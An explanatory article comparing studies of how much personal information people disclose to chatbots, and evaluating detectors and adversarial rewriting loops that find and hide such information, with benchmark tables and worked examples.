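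The researchers kept only what the users had typed. They used pattern matching to replace items such as email addresses and phone numbers with placeholders. They then used a language model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, to look for 44 types of information, including medical conditions, home addresses and passwords. They instructed it to ignore public information, such as a famous person's name or a well-known place.

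The model matched expert annotators 77.5 per cent of the time. It flagged 9,623 separate problems. Where the researchers sorted these by main category, location was the largest, with 3,485. Finance had only 447 and health 327.

The list of 44 types leaves out religion, race, political opinions and sexual orientation. Mollaeefar and colleagues explain that people rarely disclose these directly and more often imply them, which makes them hard to judge reliably. This is a sensible reason, but it means the study doesn't cover claims like "Her ex-wife kept the flat." The financial types are bank accounts, cards, tax details, cryptocurrency wallets and transactions, so a mention of mortgage arrears might not count either.

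Mollaeefar and colleagues call their 8 per cent a lower bound, because people probably reveal more in conversations they never share. That is plausible, but the model's errors could also have raised the figure. If it wrongly flagged 3 per cent of roughly 92,000 harmless conversations, those errors would make up about 2,800 of the 8,131 flagged conversations. Other researchers can't easily check the figure, because the links no longer work and the team plans to delete its copies to protect the users.

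The study also found that 60 per cent of the disclosures in longer conversations came in the last quarter. The researchers suggest that people become less careful as a conversation goes on. Zaman and Garimella found no increase across people's whole chat histories. On average, the first half of a person's history contained 52 per cent of their flagged messages. Both findings can be true, since people might start each new conversation cautiously.

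### Why the rates differ so much

The main figures from the three studies measure different things.

| Study | What the researchers counted | Unit | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mireshghallah and colleagues | Anything Azure labelled as PII | Conversation | Over 70% |
| Mireshghallah and colleagues | A sensitive topic outside PII | Conversation | Almost 15% |
| Zaman and Garimella | Personal information, including what a question may imply | Message | 34.5% |
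| Mollaeefar and colleagues | Private information of 44 types | Conversation | 8.1% |

The difference in units makes the gap between 34.5 and 8.1 per cent larger than it looks. If each conversation had five messages, and each message had an independent 34.5 per cent chance of containing personal information, 88 per cent of conversations would contain some. The true figure would be lower because people often stay on one subject, so messages aren't independent. But it would still be well above 34.5 per cent unless the flagged messages were concentrated in a few conversations.

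Definitions explain much more of the difference. The next table shows the results that each study's rules suggest for four short messages. Nobody ran the tools on these messages.

| Message | Azure's PII labels | Donated histories | Shared links |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Write a story in which Maria meets Tom." | Yes, two names | Probably not | Probably not, because the people are invented |
| "How much cannabis should I put in my milk?" | No | Yes, as a habit or drug use | Probably not, as no type covers drug use |
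| "How do I pay my loan?" | No | Unclear, since the filter's instructions call it safe but the labelling instructions could count it as wealth | Probably not |
| "I live at 12 Mill Lane, Leeds." | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the home address would definitely count in all three studies. Azure would count the harmless story but not the cannabis or the loan, so we can't simply add or subtract its 70 per cent and the 15 per cent for sensitive topics. Many conversations contain both identifiers and sensitive topics, and others contain a name and nothing sensitive.

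The rates for health differ in a similar way. Healthcare makes up 4.1 per cent of the WildChat breakdown. In the donated histories, 1.8 per cent of messages are about physical or mental health. The shared conversations contained 327 problems mainly about health, so at most a third of 1 per cent of conversations included one. A general question about steroids counts in the first study but probably wouldn't in the third.

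The measured rate also depends on which conversations are studied, even when the definition stays the same. Mollaeefar and colleagues found private information in 7 per cent of ChatGPT conversations, 10 per cent of Gemini conversations and 37 per cent of Copilot conversations. Copilot users may reveal more, perhaps because they use it for work, or the shared links the researchers found may have been unusual. Because 87 per cent of the conversations came from ChatGPT, the overall rate of 8 per cent mostly describes ChatGPT users who had shared a link.

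## How far methods that look for claims close the gap

If detectors miss "Dana Whitfield has bipolar disorder" (sentence B) only because they have no label for illness, a developer can fix that by adding one. A debt label should likewise let detectors catch "She is three months behind on her mortgage" (C). New labels should help less with "Dana spends every Thursday at the oncology day unit" (D) and "Her ex-wife kept the flat" (E), because neither sentence names the attribute it reveals.

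A detector that looks for illnesses also has to ignore mentions of illness that aren't about a particular person. For example, a health article might say "Bipolar disorder often begins in early adulthood", and a good detector should leave that sentence unmarked.

### Word lists and custom recognizers

The easiest extension to build is a word list. Presidio lets users add their own recognizers, each built from a word list or a regular expression.

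A recognizer with a list of illnesses would mark "bipolar disorder" in B. It would also mark those words in the health article and in "Dana Whitfield does not have bipolar disorder", because it only compares characters.

Debt is harder to match because people describe it in many ways. The pattern `behind on (her|his|their) (mortgage|rent)` matches C but misses "She hasn't paid the bank since May". It also wrongly matches "She has never been behind on her mortgage".

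A pattern can even catch an implied claim if the developer anticipated the wording. The pattern `[Hh]er ex-wife` matches E and would rarely match a sentence about a man. But the developer would need another pattern for "Dana and her girlfriend", and probably nobody would think to include hook turns, which gave away the Melbourne commuter. Adding "oncology" would catch D, but it would also match sentences about oncology nurses.

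### Medical entity recognition

Medical NER works like ordinary NER, except that its training text has labels for illnesses, symptoms and drugs. It can recognise an illness that nobody put on a list, because it also learns from the surrounding words. It should mark "bipolar disorder" in B and in the health article, and nothing in C or E.

Researchers who work on clinical notes have gone further in detecting claims about people than most developers of privacy tools, because a doctor needs to know whether the patient has an illness mentioned in the notes. In a 2010 competition organised by Özlem Uzuner and colleagues, the best system found medical problems, tests and treatments with an F1 score of 85.2 per cent. In a separate task, teams classified each problem as present, absent, possible, conditional, hypothetical or someone else's. The best F1 score was 93.6 per cent, though the organisers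 had already marked the problems.

Software of this kind can distinguish "has bipolar disorder" from "does not have bipolar disorder" and "her father has bipolar disorder". It identifies the polarity and certainty of a claim, and partly identifies whose illness it is. But it relies on every note being about one patient, and an email or a magazine article has no designated patient. It also classifies only problems that the text names, so it has nothing to classify in D.

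### Labels supplied at run time

GLiNER, one of the tools in RAT-Bench, lets users type in labels when they run it. Someone could ask for "mental illness", "debt" and "sexual orientation" without retraining the model. The model turns each label and each candidate span into a vector, which is a list of numbers. It then scores the match as

score = σ(s · q),

where s is the vector for the span, q is the vector for the label, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. If s · q is 2, for example, the score is 0.88. The tool returns the spans that score above a threshold.

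This removes the fixed list but still marks spans of text. With those labels, GLiNER should find the illness in B and may well mark "three months behind on her mortgage" in C. It might mark "ex-wife" in E as sexual orientation, but then it would probably also do so in "His ex-wife kept the flat". It would also mark the illness in the health article, because that span does name an illness.

A model that accepts any label isn't necessarily good at finding what the label describes. In RAT-Bench, Krčo and colleagues found that after GLiNER had processed the texts, re-identification rates were 67 per cent for standard mentions, 71 per cent for non-standard ones and 28 per cent for implied ones. GLiNER did much worse than Presidio on standard mentions, the easiest kind, and slightly better on the other two.

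### Classifiers for sensitive topics

A topic classifier labels a whole text. Simple classifiers rely on word counts and give more weight to rare words. A common formula, TF-IDF, multiplies the number of times a word occurs in a text by log(N/n), where N is the number of texts in the collection and n is the number that contain the word. In a collection of 1,000 texts, log(N/n) is about 4.6 for a word found in 10 texts and about 0.1 for a word found in 900. The classifier combines these weights into a probability for each topic.

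Topic classifiers do better on D than the prediction suggests. D names no illness, but the word "oncology" makes its topic health, so a classifier should flag it. It should also label B as health and C as finance. It is more likely to label E as family or housing, and neither label suggests that the sentence reveals anyone's sexual orientation.

However, even a classifier that always gets the topic right can raise a false alarm about a claim about a person, because it also correctly labels the health article as health. GPT-4's topic labels for WildChat were right 87 per cent of the time, but they included healthcare for the question about steroids in Estonia.

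### Models trained on self-disclosures

In *Reducing Privacy Risks in Online Self-Disclosures with Language Models* (2024), Dou and colleagues trained a model on Reddit posts in which annotators had marked what writers revealed about themselves. The 19 types of disclosure include health, mental health, finance and sexual orientation. The model's F1 score was just over 65 per cent, with credit for spans that only partly matched the annotators'.

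This is much closer to looking for claims. The annotators marked "I have bipolar disorder" because the writer was describing herself, so the model could learn to distinguish that from a general remark about the illness. But it looks for what writers say about themselves, and all the sentences about Dana are in the third person. If Dana wrote them in the first person, the model should find B and C, and probably D. It might mark "my ex-wife" as a mention of a partner, but that reveals the writer's orientation only if she has said that she is a woman.

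In *Measuring, Modeling, and Helping People Account for Privacy Risks in Online Self-Disclosures* (2024), Krsek, Kabra and colleagues had 21 Reddit users try the model on their own posts. The users rejected 41.8 per cent of the 851 spans it marked. Some of these spans were about hypothetical situations or fictional characters. The study didn't test general articles, but a model that mistakes a fictional character's life for the writer's could plausibly also mistake an article about bipolar disorder for a disclosure by its writer.

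Even so, the users liked having the model. It helped them catch slips and see risks they hadn't noticed. They wanted it to explain its warnings and take account of where they were posting and whom they were worried about. For example, a person who joins a forum for people with bipolar disorder has usually decided to mention the illness.

Dou and colleagues also trained a model to replace disclosures with vaguer wording. In *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4 could infer more from real Reddit comments after this replacement than after Azure's masking. Yan and colleagues report the reverse for synthetic conversations, where 47 per cent of attributes were still inferred after the replacement and 56 per cent after Azure's masking. Staab and colleagues conclude that the replacement method works well for its intended use but falls short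 on attributes that the writer didn't state directly, as one would expect if a new label fixes only part of the problem.

### Asking a language model to judge a text

A developer can also ask a language model what the text reveals about each person. The instructions can require the five parts of a claim, so that for B the model returns something like (Dana Whitfield, mental health, bipolar disorder, has, certain). None of the other methods returns anything in that form.

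A capable model should connect "she" in C to Dana if it is given the preceding sentence. It should work out from E that Dana has been married to a woman, and return nothing for the health article. D is the hardest case, because the right answer is that Dana may have cancer, and a model could easily drop the "may".

Unlike a word list, a model judge can therefore report a claim that the text doesn't support, much as Llama misidentified half the women in the donated ChatGPT histories as men. The closest figure to an accuracy rate for health claims is the model's 77.5 per cent agreement with experts in the study of shared chatbot links. That study covered medical conditions among many other things, but not sexual orientation.

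The next table shows each method's expected output, based on how the method works. Nobody ran the methods on the sentences.

| Method | B | C | D | E | Health article |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list or custom pattern | The illness | The debt, if a pattern fits | "oncology", if listed | Nothing, unless someone listed "her ex-wife" | False alarm |
| Medical NER | The illness | Nothing | Perhaps the unit | Nothing | False alarm |
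| GLiNER with labels for illness, debt and orientation | The illness | Probably the debt | Perhaps the unit | Perhaps "ex-wife" | False alarm |
| Topic classifier | Health | Finance | Health | Family or housing | False alarm |
| Self-disclosure model, sentences in the first person | Mental health | Finance | Probably health | Perhaps a partner | Should be nothing, but uncertain |
| Model judge | Dana has the illness | Dana is in debt | Dana may have cancer | Dana has been married to a woman | Nothing |

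### How often the detectors are right

In *Safer Reasoning Traces*, Ahrend, Eder and colleagues (2026) compared several of these approaches on the same task. They put 11 types of invented personal details, from names and job titles to card numbers, into prompts for six language models. They then asked the models questions that drew the details out, and checked whether each detector flagged them. The study leaves out health and political views, so its comparison of the detectors on identifiers can't show how they would do on claims.

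Recall is the share of the repeated details that a detector caught. Macro F1 gives each type of detail equal weight. Weighted F1 counts a card or social security number nine times as much as a name or job title, and a phone number or date of birth three times as much.

| Detector | Recall | Macro F1 | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written patterns | 41% | 47% | 63% |
| Word-count classifier | 32% | 39% | 31% |
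| GLiNER2 | 56% | 54% | 84% |
| Model judge, o4-mini | 49% | 60% | 68% |
| Model judge, Claude Opus | 85% | 85% | 74% |

Claude Opus caught the most details, but GLiNER2, a model with only 205 million parameters, scored higher when the most dangerous numbers were given more weight. Claude Opus occasionally missed one of those numbers. OpenAI's o4-mini caught details no better than GLiNER2 did, so replacing a detector with a language model doesn't in itself improve detection.

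The best judge, Opus, also varied widely around its average. Its weighted F1 was above 99 per cent on text from Llama and Mixtral, but 26 per cent on text from DeepSeek-R1, whose long chains of reasoning caused problems for every detector to some extent. Hand-written patterns did best on DeepSeek-R1's text, with 64 per cent. GLiNER2 never fell below 62 per cent on any model's text. An organisation that tested the Opus judge only on Llama's output would greatly overestimate its reliability.

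Model judges can also leak the personal details they are supposed to protect. During development, Ahrend and colleagues found that their judge tended to echo its instructions and give wordy answers, which risked repeating those details. To address this, they forbade repetition and fixed the answer format.

### Inferring, rewriting and inferring again

All these detectors flag what they find and leave the writer to deal with it. Staab and colleagues propose adversarial anonymization, which uses one language model to attack the text and another to repair it. The method starts with the original text, t₀, and a list of attributes to protect, A. Each round has two steps.

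1. The inference model reads the current text, tᵢ, and tries to work out every attribute on the list. Its guesses, with the reasoning behind them, are Aᵢ.
2. The rewriting model receives tᵢ and Aᵢ. It removes the cues behind the guesses or makes them vaguer, which produces the next version, tᵢ₊₁.

The loop repeats until the inference model can't infer anything on the list or the text has been through a set number of rounds. Both models receive only the current version, so the inference model is in the same position as a stranger who reads the finished text.

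As an invented example, suppose the list includes health and the text is D. The inference model might infer cancer from "oncology day unit", and the rewriting model might change the sentence to "Dana spends every Thursday at the hospital." In the next round, the inference model might still infer that Dana has regular treatment, and the rewriting model could change the sentence to "Dana is away on Thursdays." This reveals less about Dana and is still a complete sentence, whereas Presidio would remove "Thursday" and leave the oncology unit in the text.

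The loop has to consider the text as a whole, as one of the paper's examples shows. A writer says they were 9 when the first iPhone came out and are now 25. A tool that masks only one of these statements has a recall of 50 per cent, but a reader can still work out the writer's age from the other.

### Results against masking

Staab and colleagues tested the loop on 426 of the Reddit profiles from their earlier experiment, with the same eight attributes. GPT-4 made the inferences and rewrote the text, then tried to infer the attributes from the finished version. The last column shows each result as a share of GPT-4's accuracy on the original text.

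| Text | Attributes GPT-4 inferred correctly | Share of the original figure |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.7% | 100% |
| Masked by Azure | 66.3% | 76% |
| After three rounds of the loop | 45.3% | 52% |
| After five rounds of the loop | 41.6% | 48% |

The 66.3 per cent is therefore a genuine result, but it applies to Azure, whose entity types include Presidio's, and not to Presidio itself. It is higher than the 54 per cent GPT-4 reached on masked comments in the earlier experiment. Most of the difference is probably because the newer figure also covers sex, education and relationship status, for which Azure had no suitable labels.

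Without feedback from the inference model, five rounds of rewriting by GPT-4 gave less protection than two rounds with it. The feedback describes how a stranger would guess details such as the writer's city, so GPT-4 can change the words that reveal them.

The loop was best at hiding precise facts. GPT-4 could still name the right city 24.6 per cent of the time after Azure, but only 1.3 per cent of the time after three rounds of the loop. For countries, the figures were 59.2 and 46.1 per cent. Spelling, prices and sport can point to an American writer throughout a comment, and the rewriting model can't remove all of these clues without writing a different comment. Knowing someone's country narrows down who they are much less than knowing their city.

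Some of the correct guesses that remain may come from statistical bias rather than from information leaked by the text. In some comments about which shade of lipstick to wear, the loop had removed every mention of the writer's sex, but GPT-4 still guessed correctly from the topic alone that she was a woman. Staab and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate whether its correct guesses rested on evidence in the text or on statistical bias, and it attributed them to bias more often after the loop. A guess from the topic can still hurt someone, but editing can't stop a reader from making one.

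In a study with 50 participants, readers strongly preferred the loop's rewritten texts, which scored 0.89 out of 1 for readability, compared with 0.38 for Azure's. They considered 93 per cent of the loop's texts usable in an online conversation, compared with 37 per cent of Azure's. The texts kept less of their original meaning with more rounds of rewriting, and the score for this fell from 0.79 after one round to 0.67 after three.

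### Repeating the comparison

Other researchers have since run the same loop with newer models. Shen, Xu and colleagues (2026) used DeepSeek-V3.2 in *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant*. Yan and colleagues used GPT-4o for the rewriting and the attack, but copied their Azure figures from Staab and colleagues, whose attacker was GPT-4. The table shows the share of attributes the attacker inferred.

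| Test | Original | Azure | Loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues, PersonalReddit | 65.0% | 41.1% | 36.5% |
| Shen and colleagues, SynthPAI | 60.7% | 49.9% | 33.4% |
| Yan and colleagues, synthetic conversations | 71.2% | 56.0% | 25.7% |
| Yan and colleagues, SynthPAI | 70.6% | 62.0% | 41.9% |

The loop beats masking in every comparison, but by less than five percentage points in the top row. Despite its name, that row doesn't repeat the original test. Shen and colleagues describe their PersonalReddit data as question-and-answer pairs, which matches the synthetic conversations the Swiss team released, not the real comments it kept private.

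In their results, the gap between the methods is much wider on SynthPAI, where the invented writers were instructed not to state their attributes. The gap is clearest for occupation, where the attacker inferred 70.7 per cent of occupations from the original comments, 63.4 per cent after Azure and 12.7 per cent after the loop. On PersonalReddit, Azure hid location slightly better than the loop, with the attacker inferring 10.2 per cent of locations after Azure and 16.3 per cent after the loop. Masking compares well with the loop when the clue is a place name, but does very little when the clue is a description of someone's working day.

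Yan and colleagues refined the loop by also giving the rewriting model a list of the words that most influenced the attacker and a step-by-step account of the attacker's reasoning. With GPT-4o as the attacker, this lowered the attacker's accuracy on SynthPAI from 41.9 to 33.9 per cent. On the synthetic conversations it made no real difference (26.7 per cent against 25.7).

In their test with a smaller attacker, rewriting worked less well for some attributes than for others. The attacker's accuracy on location fell from 74 to 7 per cent, but its accuracy on income fell only from 51 to 41. An attacker choosing among a few income bands will often be right by luck. For the same reason, the drop in accuracy on gender from 79 to 53 per cent is better than it looks, since a coin toss would score about 50.

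### What happens when the list is wrong

The loop still starts with a list of attributes, so it could have the same weakness as the detectors it is meant to replace. Krčo and colleagues tested this by giving it four lists. They used GPT-4.1 for the inference, the rewriting and the final attack.

The exact list contained all 15 types of detail that RAT-Bench uses: six direct identifiers and nine characteristics. The extended list added ten other attributes from the same census survey. The partial list had five of the 15, chosen at random. The last list was the one Presidio uses, with its general and American entity types. The table gives the share of people the attacker re-identified.

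| List given to the loop | Standard mentions | Non-standard mentions | Implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 2% | 18% | 18% |
| Extended | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Partial | 44% | 64% | 22% |
| Presidio's | 56% | 84% | 26% |
| No anonymization | 100% | 98% | 32% |

With the exact list, the loop outperformed every other tool in the benchmark. With Presidio's list, it did worse than Presidio itself, re-identifying 56 per cent of people from standard mentions compared with Presidio's 41 per cent. The loop used the same models with both lists. GPT-4.1 could detect that someone was a divorced gaming worker, but with Presidio's list it was not asked to look for marital status or occupation.

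This is good evidence that the list matters more than the method of searching, at least for details that the text states. It also suggests that an overly long list does little harm. Adding ten irrelevant attributes raised the rate for standard mentions by six people in 100, while removing ten relevant ones raised it by 42. The longer list did better on the implied texts, though a difference of eight people could be partly chance.

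The implied texts also show the limits of that explanation. Even with the exact list, the loop prevented only 14 of the 32 re-identifications. A label specifies what to look for, but the model still has to link a detail such as taking the BART to work to that label. The same model also attacked the text at the end, so a better attacker might have found more.

In practice, nobody has the exact list of attributes. Benchmark designers choose the attributes first and write the texts around them, whereas a company starts with the texts. Staab and colleagues leave mental health and sexual preferences to future research. With their eight attributes, nothing would direct the loop to change B or D to hide Dana's health. It might protect her in E by accident, because relationship status is on the list and the rewriting model might replace "ex-wife" with "former partner".

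A language model can help write the list, as in the version of AURA that chose attributes for each interview. With an open list, the method must also decide what to leave alone. Shen and colleagues have a model first work out why someone is writing, then set a limit on how much the text may reveal about each attribute. For example, someone who asks for advice about debt has to mention the debt, but not their city.

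Their method kept more of the original text than the loop did, with a utility score of 92 per cent against 72 on SynthPAI. It also let the attacker infer more attributes, 41.0 per cent against 33.4. Some of that difference may be information that the writers needed to include, but the score doesn't distinguish it from information they would have wanted to hide.

The loop also protects only a chosen person in a text, and in SPIA's court judgments it usually left other people more exposed.

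### What identifier-based detectors do well

Presidio and Azure are still useful, because removing a name and a phone number makes most people harder to find. The developers don't claim to do much more, and Microsoft and OpenAI both warn users not to treat their detectors as a guarantee.

A single pass with a language model isn't obviously better, either. The next table shows the average RAT-Bench results for the six NER-based tools and for the five combinations of a language model and a prompt.

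| Tools | Standard mentions | Non-standard mentions | Implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| No anonymization | 100% | 98% | 32% |
| NER-based tools, average of six | 41% | 68% | 30% |
| Language models with a prompt, average of five | 38% | 67% | 26% |

The averages are nearly the same, although the best language model kept more of the harmless text than Azure did. The tools within each group differ far more than the groups do, so choosing a good NER tool may matter more than choosing a language model.

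Identifier-based detectors are also easier to check. Anyone can see from a regular expression why it matched, and it always matches the same strings. Ahrend and colleagues point out that NER models and model judges lack this transparency. A judge is a second model whose mistakes are hard to predict, and an attacker may be able to manipulate its prompt. Masking also can't add false information to a text. Staab and colleagues have good reason to prefer rewriting, but they accept that masking suits legal documents and patient records, where people need to be sure that only the masked words have changed.

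The loop also costs more than Presidio, which is free and runs on an ordinary computer. With GPT-4, the loop cost less than $0.035 per comment per round, so a million comments at three rounds each could cost up to $105,000. Open models narrow this difference in cost, and Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters protected the Reddit comments almost as well as GPT-4. They also let a company anonymize its customers' messages on its own machines, without disclosing them to an outside provider.

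Errors also accumulate over a long document, whichever tool a company uses. If a detector has an independent 5 per cent chance of missing each identifier, it has about a 23 per cent chance (1 − 0.95⁵) of missing at least one in a text that contains five. Krčo and colleagues found that Presidio's re-identification rate rose quickly as they added direct identifiers to a text.

Ahrend and colleagues recommend combining methods. A fairly natural split is to use patterns to catch card and phone numbers, which costs almost nothing, and a language model to search the remaining text for claims. For someone who writes a few employment references a month, the model costs very little, and the writer can check each warning against what they know about Dana. A company with a million support messages can't check every warning by hand, so it must decide how many false alarms it will accept for each claim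 it catches.
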